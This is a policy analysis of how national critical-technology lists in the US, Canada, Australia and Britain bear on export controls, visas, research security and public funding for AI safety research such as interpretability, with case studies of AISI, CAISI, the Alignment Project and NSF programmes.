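The U.S. Code sets out how the American government places export controls on emerging technologies. Several agencies together identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether controls would stop it spreading, and they must let the public comment. The Commerce Department must then control each identified technology, at least by requiring a licence for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

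The CET list can influence what the agencies look at. In *White House Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024), the law firm Arnold & Porter told companies to expect the list to help guide export controls, but stressed that a listing did not impose them automatically.

Commerce has been slow to use these powers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place* reports that a congressional commission criticised Commerce for asking the public which technologies to control and then not producing the lists that a 2018 law required. The same firm's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* explains that Commerce later dropped the distinction between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies to speed up its work. Researchers who worry about export controls should therefore watch for Commerce's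 notices, which will give them a chance to object.

Investment screening partly depends on the same decisions. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. If Commerce controls a company's technology, some foreign investors must notify CFIUS before they buy a stake. A CET listing alone doesn't create this duty, although CFIUS can also review deals that nobody had to report. In the 2026 strategy, the White House asks CFIUS to consider American technology leadership when assessing deals, and wants to expand the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies. But the chapter on these protections doesn't mention the CET list, which is in an appendix to the strategy.

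Visa decisions depend more on a person's ties than on their field. Under Proclamation 10043 of May 2020, the United States bars Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy", meaning its efforts to acquire foreign technology for its armed forces. The proclamation mentions "critical and emerging technologies", but it predates the first CET list by five months. The State Department indicated that AI was among the technologies covered, according to Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*.

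The PIE News described a fifth-year doctoral student who worked on AI in transportation. After she visited her family in China, American officials cited the proclamation when they refused her a visa to return. She had to continue her course remotely and could not complete her doctorate.

More AI researchers may now have ties that count against them when they apply for visas. In June 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of Chinese military companies that includes Alibaba and Baidu. Law and Border's *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that links to such companies may lead to refusals. A student who had worked for Alibaba for a summer could have trouble getting a visa even if the White House removed AI from the CET list.

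A listing may also help some foreign researchers. The White House used the 2024 list to define which experts should have an easier visa process, and its 2026 strategy calls for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in critical fields. Graham (2026) noted in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that this position departs from the 2025 National Security Strategy, which held that global talent undercuts American workers.

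### Research security, and practice in Canada and Australia

The Department of War screens the people involved in proposals for university research. Under rules updated in March (Department of War, 2026), it may not fund research that involves collaboration with an organisation on its "Prohibited Entity Lists" or uses such an organisation's equipment. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* reports that the number of these lists rose from four to 13. The department is also developing automated vetting and plans yearly spot checks of its awards.

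NSF makes more use of a technology list. Its *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) announced security reviews that would begin with quantum research and later cover all the key technology areas in the CHIPS and Science Act, including AI. NSF could therefore review an AI project because Congress had named its field. Instead of rejecting the project, NSF might ask for more frequent reports or ask researchers to give up money from a worrying source.

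Congress wanted NSF to list the research areas with security implications. NSF replied that such a list could be counterproductive (Zhang, 2024, *Getting to 'Yes'*). It relied on advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists, that a list could restrict some researchers too much and still miss less obvious risks. According to NSF, JASON also held that openness in fundamental research improves national security.

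Kelvin Droegemeier, who headed OSTP in Trump's first term, pointed out that applicants would probably word their proposals to avoid NSF's extra conditions. An applicant might add "interpretability" to please a funder and leave out a possible use in drones to avoid a security review. Analysts who rely on proposals could therefore overcount some subjects and undercount others.

Canada connects its list to restrictions most directly. Its 2024 research policy excludes people with certain foreign ties, so adding a subject to the list changes who may work on it with a federal grant.

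In November 2022 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, ordered three Chinese companies to sell their stakes in Canadian lithium firms, days after the government had tightened its policy on investment in critical minerals by foreign state-owned companies. Lithium was on Canada's critical minerals list, but the legal basis for the orders was a security review of each investment.

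Australia keeps its restrictions separate from its List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest, consistent with its promise not to regulate with that list. Export officials use the Defence and Strategic Goods List, and visa officials use a legal instrument that names critical technologies. The government can refuse a visa to an applicant who poses an unreasonable risk of an unwanted transfer of those technologies. An Australian safety researcher can therefore face restrictions on AI, but would have to check these other documents to find them.

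### What an interpretability group could face

Suppose an interpretability group at an American university has two Chinese doctoral students, a partner laboratory in Toronto and regular co-authors at a university in Beijing. The group studies models whose parameters anyone can download, and it publishes all its results.

American export rules barely affect AI safety research. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, excludes from the rules the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

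The exemption matters even if nothing leaves the country, because Commerce treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export to the student's home country. Under the 2018 Code of Federal Regulations, the group could also send drafts intended for publication to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and the organisers of open conferences.

The Beijing university might be on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. BIS says a collaboration limited to fundamental research does not need a licence even then, but the group might need one to ship the university a server.

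Suppose an AI company offers the group access to the parameters of an unreleased model. The exemption covers what researchers produce, but not controlled technology that others give them for the research, so the students might need a licence to work with the parameters. The company could ask to check the paper for confidential information, or to delay publication briefly while it applied for a patent, without affecting the exemption for the findings. If the company could block their publication, the group would lose the exemption for as long as the company had that power. Even then, whether the group needed a licence would depend on the technology, the destination and the recipient.

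A Pentagon grant would be harder to get, because the Pentagon's security rules apply specifically to fundamental research. If the proposal included joint work with the Beijing university and that university was on one of the 13 lists, the Pentagon could not normally fund it. If the group's leader had only co-written papers with someone there in the past five years, the Pentagon would require measures to reduce the risk, but it could not reject the proposal for co-authorship alone. Hogan Lovells calls this focus on co-authors "a real challenge" for universities, since some authors contribute very little to a paper.

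If the Toronto laboratory applied for a Canadian grant, it might have to check its team for disqualifying ties, because the study could count as machine learning, a listed research area. Planning to publish would not exempt the laboratory.

Almost none of this depends on the "Interpretability and control" entry. AI as a whole was already on the relevant lists, and many of the rules concern organisations. The entry could matter more if Commerce began to consider controls on interpretability tools, or if a cautious university compliance office treated every listed subject as restricted, even without any change in the law.

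### Is the list mainly a signal?

Capability signalling means using a list to show rivals, allies or investors that a country intends to lead in a technology. If the CET list is mainly a signal, agencies may do little about the technologies on it after the White House publishes it. The list's purpose, audience, language and lack of funding offer some evidence of whether it is mainly a signal.

The White House presents the 2026 strategy as a practical document, required by the CHIPS and Science Act and meant to give agencies "detailed guidance" on organising research. But it also calls leadership in science and technology "itself a national security objective". Willrich notes that no White House document had used the strategy's title since 1995, because other administrations put similar material in broader strategies or memos. A separate document attracts more attention, which may be why the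 White House published one, but the legal requirement may explain the decision just as well.

Most of the instructions are for federal agencies, which suggests the audience is not purely foreign. Rivals are also part of the intended audience. The White House hopes American weapons will push competitors to spend more on air and missile defences and less on offensive forces, and competitors can respond this way only if they know what the United States is building.

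In *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026), the Chinese magazine *Globe* described the strategy as a "battle map" for reorganising American scientific resources around AI. The article presented robustness in hostile conditions as one way to turn foundation models into a military advantage. A rival can reasonably see robustness as a feature of better weapons, even if American safety researchers think of it as protection against accidents and misuse.

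The language is also about winning. The White House places AI and autonomy among three priorities for "battlefield dominance and power projection", and asks agencies to maintain American leadership in every listed area. Its aim for military AI is slightly more modest, a "competitive advantage" rather than the "clear technological superiority" it wants undersea and in space. The Pentagon's shorter 2025 list came with much stronger language. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Emil Michael promised American troops would use advanced technology "to maximize lethality".

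The subfields are harder to explain as signals. Entries such as "Autonomous agent identification and authentication" and "Interpretability and control" are unlikely to alarm a foreign military, and are more useful to an official who has to sort research proposals.

A White House strategy cannot appropriate money, so the fact that this one contains no sums of money is consistent with either a signal or a serious plan. The promised AI plan will be a better test, because a budget for interpretability would be hard to explain as only a signal.

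For now, the strategy is best understood as a real but weak instruction, though its language of military competition could still affect which projects receive money. An official who has to show "leadership" will find it easier to justify funding for a tool that makes American drones more dependable than for a study showing that nobody should use a certain model in combat.

### Do private investors respond?

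A listing may also be a signal to investors. The testimony from Australia's consultation suggests that some venture capital firms respond to listings, but it cannot show whether they invested more or just described their choices in the government's terms.

Research on grants gives a reason to doubt that official approval alone attracts investment. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared small companies ranked just above and just below the cut-off for research grants from the US Energy Department. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The money itself seemed to help, possibly by paying for early technical work that reduced investors' doubts. Howell's evidence did not fit the idea that investors treated the award as a certificate of quality. A CET listing provides no money, and it covers a whole subject, so investors cannot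 use it to judge which companies are good.

A listing could also deter some investors. Arnold & Porter advised companies in listed fields to assess how interested the government was likely to be and to take legal advice if necessary. A foreign fund that wanted to buy a fifth of a start-up selling software for inspecting the internal workings of AI models might decide that a possible CFIUS review was not worth the delay. The effect would depend on where the fund's own money came from, because the White House promises in its 2026 strategy to give faster treatment to investors from allied countries who keep their distance from American adversaries.

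An analyst comparing federal grants for interpretability and evaluation before and after August 2026 could also compare venture funding for companies in those two fields over the same periods.

### Can a security argument help safety research?

Researchers may benefit even if the White House listed interpretability for military reasons. An official who does not care about the long-term risks of AI may still care whether a military system will obey orders. The July 2026 memorandum, the main guidance on research budgets, left interpretability out, but the CET list included it a month later, so it evidently had a place in the White House's security policy. In Japan, a project on misalignment received money under the heading "AI security".

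In its 2026 strategy, the White House says that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons. It does not propose restraint in AI. If a government ever did, it would need to check what another country's models can do, and evaluation researchers could help develop ways to do so.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the security argument can make AI less safe. Engineers of nuclear plants and other dangerous systems start from a risk threshold, a level of risk above which someone must act. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on any such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers instead use their own looser versions of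 terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify faster military adoption.

An interpretability team might show that a model that picks out targets in aerial photographs relies on the shape of vehicles and not on shadows. This is reassuring, but it does not establish how often the model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, or how many such mistakes are acceptable. If commanders treat the finding as proof of safety, they may deploy a dangerous system sooner than they would have without the research.

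Their argument shows how safety research can be misused, but not how often this happens or whether a listing makes it more likely. It also isn't a reason to refuse military money in every case. A funder could require the agency to set an acceptable error rate before the research begins, and let the researchers publish the result if the system fails to meet that rate.

### When safety research improves capabilities

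Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, whoever funds it. The best-known example is training on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method made models better at following instructions, which was an alignment goal, and helped make chatbots a commercial success.

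Interpretability researchers who learn which parts of a model do a task may be able to remove the rest, making the model cheaper to run. Research on control can lead companies to give AI agents more freedom because the companies trust their monitoring.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety tests also measure capability. They scored dozens of language models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, so a company could build a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. But on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

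The study can help reviewers judge claims of progress. If a funded team reports that its method made a model safer, a reviewer can ask whether a more capable model would have improved as much without the method. The study does not show that research is useless whenever its test results correlate with capability, because a more capable model may really be safer in some respects. It also covered models that are now old, and the correlations may differ for today's agents.

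Khlaaf and Myers West likewise complain that people in AI confuse safety with alignment or capabilities. But while Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals that can be separated from general improvements in capability, Khlaaf and Myers West care whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. A more accurate targeting model would satisfy them only if its remaining errors were below an agreed threshold.

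Supporters of research with both effects can reply that companies are more likely to adopt it, and that a safety method has to be used to prevent harm. A method that makes a model slower or less helpful puts a company at a disadvantage, so companies may avoid it unless a law compels them to use it. Training on human feedback spread quickly without such a law because it also improved the product.

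This is a good argument for developing such methods, but a weaker one for publicly funding them. Companies already have a reason to fund methods that improve their products, except for early research whose cost no single company could recover.

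## Public money for AI safety research that needed no list

Britain's main public spending on AI safety research began with a decision by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models and study their risks. The institute grew out of a taskforce for which his government had promised £100 million that April. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

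### AISI's budget and what it buys

DSIT (2025), the department that runs AISI, planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. In June 2025, the government set aside the £240 million for those four years as part of £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT intended the money to maintain current operations, so inflation would slowly have reduced what AISI could do.

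Ministers have since promised AISI another £120 million, announced in October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the increase alongside recent security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those incidents are a more plausible reason for the increase than a technology list.

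AISI's £120 million is part of a £415 million package that the Treasury put under the heading "AI Security". The other £295 million is for protection against disease and cyberattacks, mostly using AI as a tool.

AISI's budget is fairly large for British AI research. UKRI, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AISI's original £240 million for the same years is 15 percent of that. But AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, and much of their work is testing models. A university researcher with an idea for a new alignment method can benefit directly only from the part of the budget that AISI gives to outside researchers.

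### AISI's grants and the Alignment Project

The government announced AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and AISI later chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. AISI's *Grants* sets out a timetable of about eight to ten weeks from first application to decision, compared with about six months at NSF. AISI also asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right test of whether funding leads to additional research, but every applicant has a reason to say they meet it.

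The Alignment Project is larger and closer to the research that advocates want governments to list. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of funders, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The coalition included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, and two British public bodies, UKRI and the research agency ARIA. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

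This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. ARIA's own Safeguarded AI programme was much bigger, at £59 million.

By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The total was therefore not all government spending, and the government did not say how much of it was.

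AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging roughly £450,000. It rejected more than nine in ten applications, while Japan's JST had trouble filling its places for AI security research. The calls differed in many ways, but AISI's worldwide competition on alignment clearly had no shortage of interested researchers.

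AISI also defined the subject more clearly than the CET list. AISI's *Our priority research areas* requires a project to address either how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt to, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

The winners come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and memory affect an AI system's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

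An American official could probably fund the first project under "Interpretability and control". The economists' project and the Stanford project would qualify only under the broad meaning of "control". The Stanford team will also test whether a design change makes training faster, so even a call devoted to alignment can fund work that improves capabilities.

The programme may not last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

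### Whether Britain's own lists played a part

In March 2023 the British government named AI one of five critical technologies in its Science and Technology Framework. It announced the £100 million for the taskforce the following month, so the listing could have helped secure the money. But ChatGPT was only a few months old and ministers were paying close attention to AI, which could explain both decisions.

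What came later shows less sign of a list. Neither of the government's two announcements about the Alignment Project mentions one. Ministers justified the project by citing the risks of uncontrolled AI, national security, and the public trust needed for people to adopt the technology. DSIT's research plans mention "critical technologies" as an example of the work UKRI does for the department, while AISI has its own budget line. Britain's other relevant list, the 17 sensitive areas in its investment law, concerns company acquisitions and provides no grants.

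### The American centre

The closest American equivalent to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. The CET list had included "Safe and/or secure AI" since 2022, but only the order gave agencies specific tasks.

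Congress funds CAISI through the 2026 appropriations law, which President Trump signed on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The accompanying instructions, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, require NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its "ongoing" AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for work through CAISI. NIST can therefore meet the $55 million minimum with projects it was already running, and it does not have to spend any minimum amount through CAISI.

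The think tank IFP puts CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. That is under 2 percent of the $965 million that NSF alone planned to spend on AI in 2025, and far less than the $5 billion that the White House has pledged for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

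For fiscal 2027, the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, say the money would pay for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems, including their use in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological threats, and for analysis of Chinese models. They say the money would also speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad, so not all of the increase would be for safety.

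Little of the money for a bigger CAISI would reach universities. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the tasks the AI Action Plan gives it, but in that estimate contracts and grants add only 10 percent to the cost of staff and overheads. A bigger CAISI would employ more evaluation specialists, but university researchers who study the internal workings of models would still have to look elsewhere for grants.

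CAISI's supporters have sought money directly from Congress. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent in April, four months before interpretability appeared on the CET list, members of the House asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's work on AI and named interpretability, testing and evaluation. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

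Funding has not protected CAISI from political interference. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing assessments of models in June. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director resigned after three months. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a centre with no permanent leader, whose staff were reporting to the White House. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer found that it had almost six times CAISI's funding and seemed to have more influence within its government.

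### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The United States has also funded outside safety research through a named solicitation. In 2023 NSF started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy and a related charitable funder, Good Ventures. The programme paid for basic research on how to design safe machine-learning systems and how to show that they are safe. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards that October.

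NSF excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, a rule the CET list does not have. For example, a team could not qualify for NSF funding by arguing that a more accurate image classifier would cause fewer accidents.

The 2022 CET list may have given NSF staff an argument for the programme, but the charities' money was a more concrete reason to go ahead. The solicitation covered 2023 and 2024. AI Forge is now the nearest thing to it, but its 12-month projects leave less room for basic research.

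### Canada and Australia

In its 2024 budget, Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened that November. That was about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of it for computing power. The institute does some work inside government and funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also backs the Alignment Project.

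Australian ministers announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. The government's National AI Plan, published a week later, put existing AI funding at more than A$460 million, so the institute added the equivalent of 6 or 7 percent to that total. Its role includes testing and monitoring AI systems, and it has also joined the Alignment Project, which pays for outside research.

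Australia's institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whose critical technology list has no entry for AI safety.

| Case | Immediate cause | Latest budget or award | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Prime minister's decision before a summit | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Testing and in-house research, with some grants |
| Alignment Project | AISI's initiative, with public, charitable and company partners | £27 million for the first round | Outside research |
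| CAISI | Executive order | About $15 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Testing and standards |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF's partnership with charitable funders | $10.9 million in its first awards, in 2023 | Outside research |
| Canada's institute | Budget decision | C$50 million over five years | In-house and outside research |
| Australia's institute | Ministers' decision | A$29.9 million | Testing and monitoring |

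### A listing compared with the alternatives

In these cases, governments funded safety research in four ways that did not need a listing: a budget line, a dedicated institute, a named solicitation, and money shared with charities or companies.

| Tool | Speed | Size | Durability | Ease of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Two years from list to first AI security awards in Japan | Nothing by itself | Until the next edition | Easy, unless a funder reserves money |
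| Budget line | Often more than a year from request to money | $10 million for CAISI in 2026 | Yearly in the United States, four years for AISI | Easy if the wording covers ongoing work |
| Dedicated institute | About six months from taskforce money to AISI | £60 million a year for AISI | Survives elections, but its purpose may change | Harder, since it has its own staff and accounts |
| Named solicitation | About seven months from launch to awards for the Alignment Project | Roughly £10 million to £30 million | Often only one or two rounds | Harder, since reviewers read each proposal |
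| Shared funding | Raised the Alignment Project's total by 80 percent in seven months | £5.6 million from OpenAI | Depends on several partners | Harder, but partners may have given the money anyway |

For a researcher who needs a grant soon, a named solicitation is the best of these. It is fast, defines what counts as safety research, and leaves a record of who won. Its weakness is that officials can decide not to hold another round.

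An institute is slower to reach outside researchers but can do more over time. AISI had a budget and its own alignment specialists before it launched the Alignment Project, so it could write a sensible call for proposals, advise applicants and persuade companies to contribute. But CAISI, which is about as old, has produced no comparable grant programme, probably because it has had so little money.

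Shared funding is attractive to finance ministries, but the partners might have spent the same money on research anyway. If OpenAI had already planned to spend £5.6 million on outside alignment research, its contribution changed who chose the projects but not how much research took place. Companies that pay for research into the faults of their own products may also want to influence what researchers study, which is a good reason to have independent reviewers choose the projects.

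### Using a listing to support another tool

A listing can still help an official who controls money justify moving it. IFP says that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 percent of a research account worth some $1.1 billion. If they shifted $5 million to interpretability, the laboratories that lost the money would object, and the leaders could reply that the White House had named the subject as critical. They would have a weaker case for shifting it to evaluation, which the August 2026 list leaves out.

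A place on the list may also help when budgets fall. NIST's 2027 request would cut its laboratory programmes by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, but Gates and Szakal say that it would protect investments in critical and emerging technologies, beginning with AI. This includes an increase for CAISI. The list seems to deserve little credit, though, because Gates and Szakal justify the increase by citing the AI Action Plan, and this administration would probably have favoured AI anyway.

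The most promising combination is a listing, a solicitation and charitable money. Suppose a foundation offers NSF $5 million for interpretability research if NSF matches it. NSF staff could cite the CET entry to show that the subject is a national priority, and the July 2026 priorities memorandum to show that the White House wants projects with outside funding. They could then reuse the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems rule that excluded work on ordinary performance. Before signing, the foundation should ask how much NSF already spends on interpretability and require NSF's $5 million to be in addition to that.
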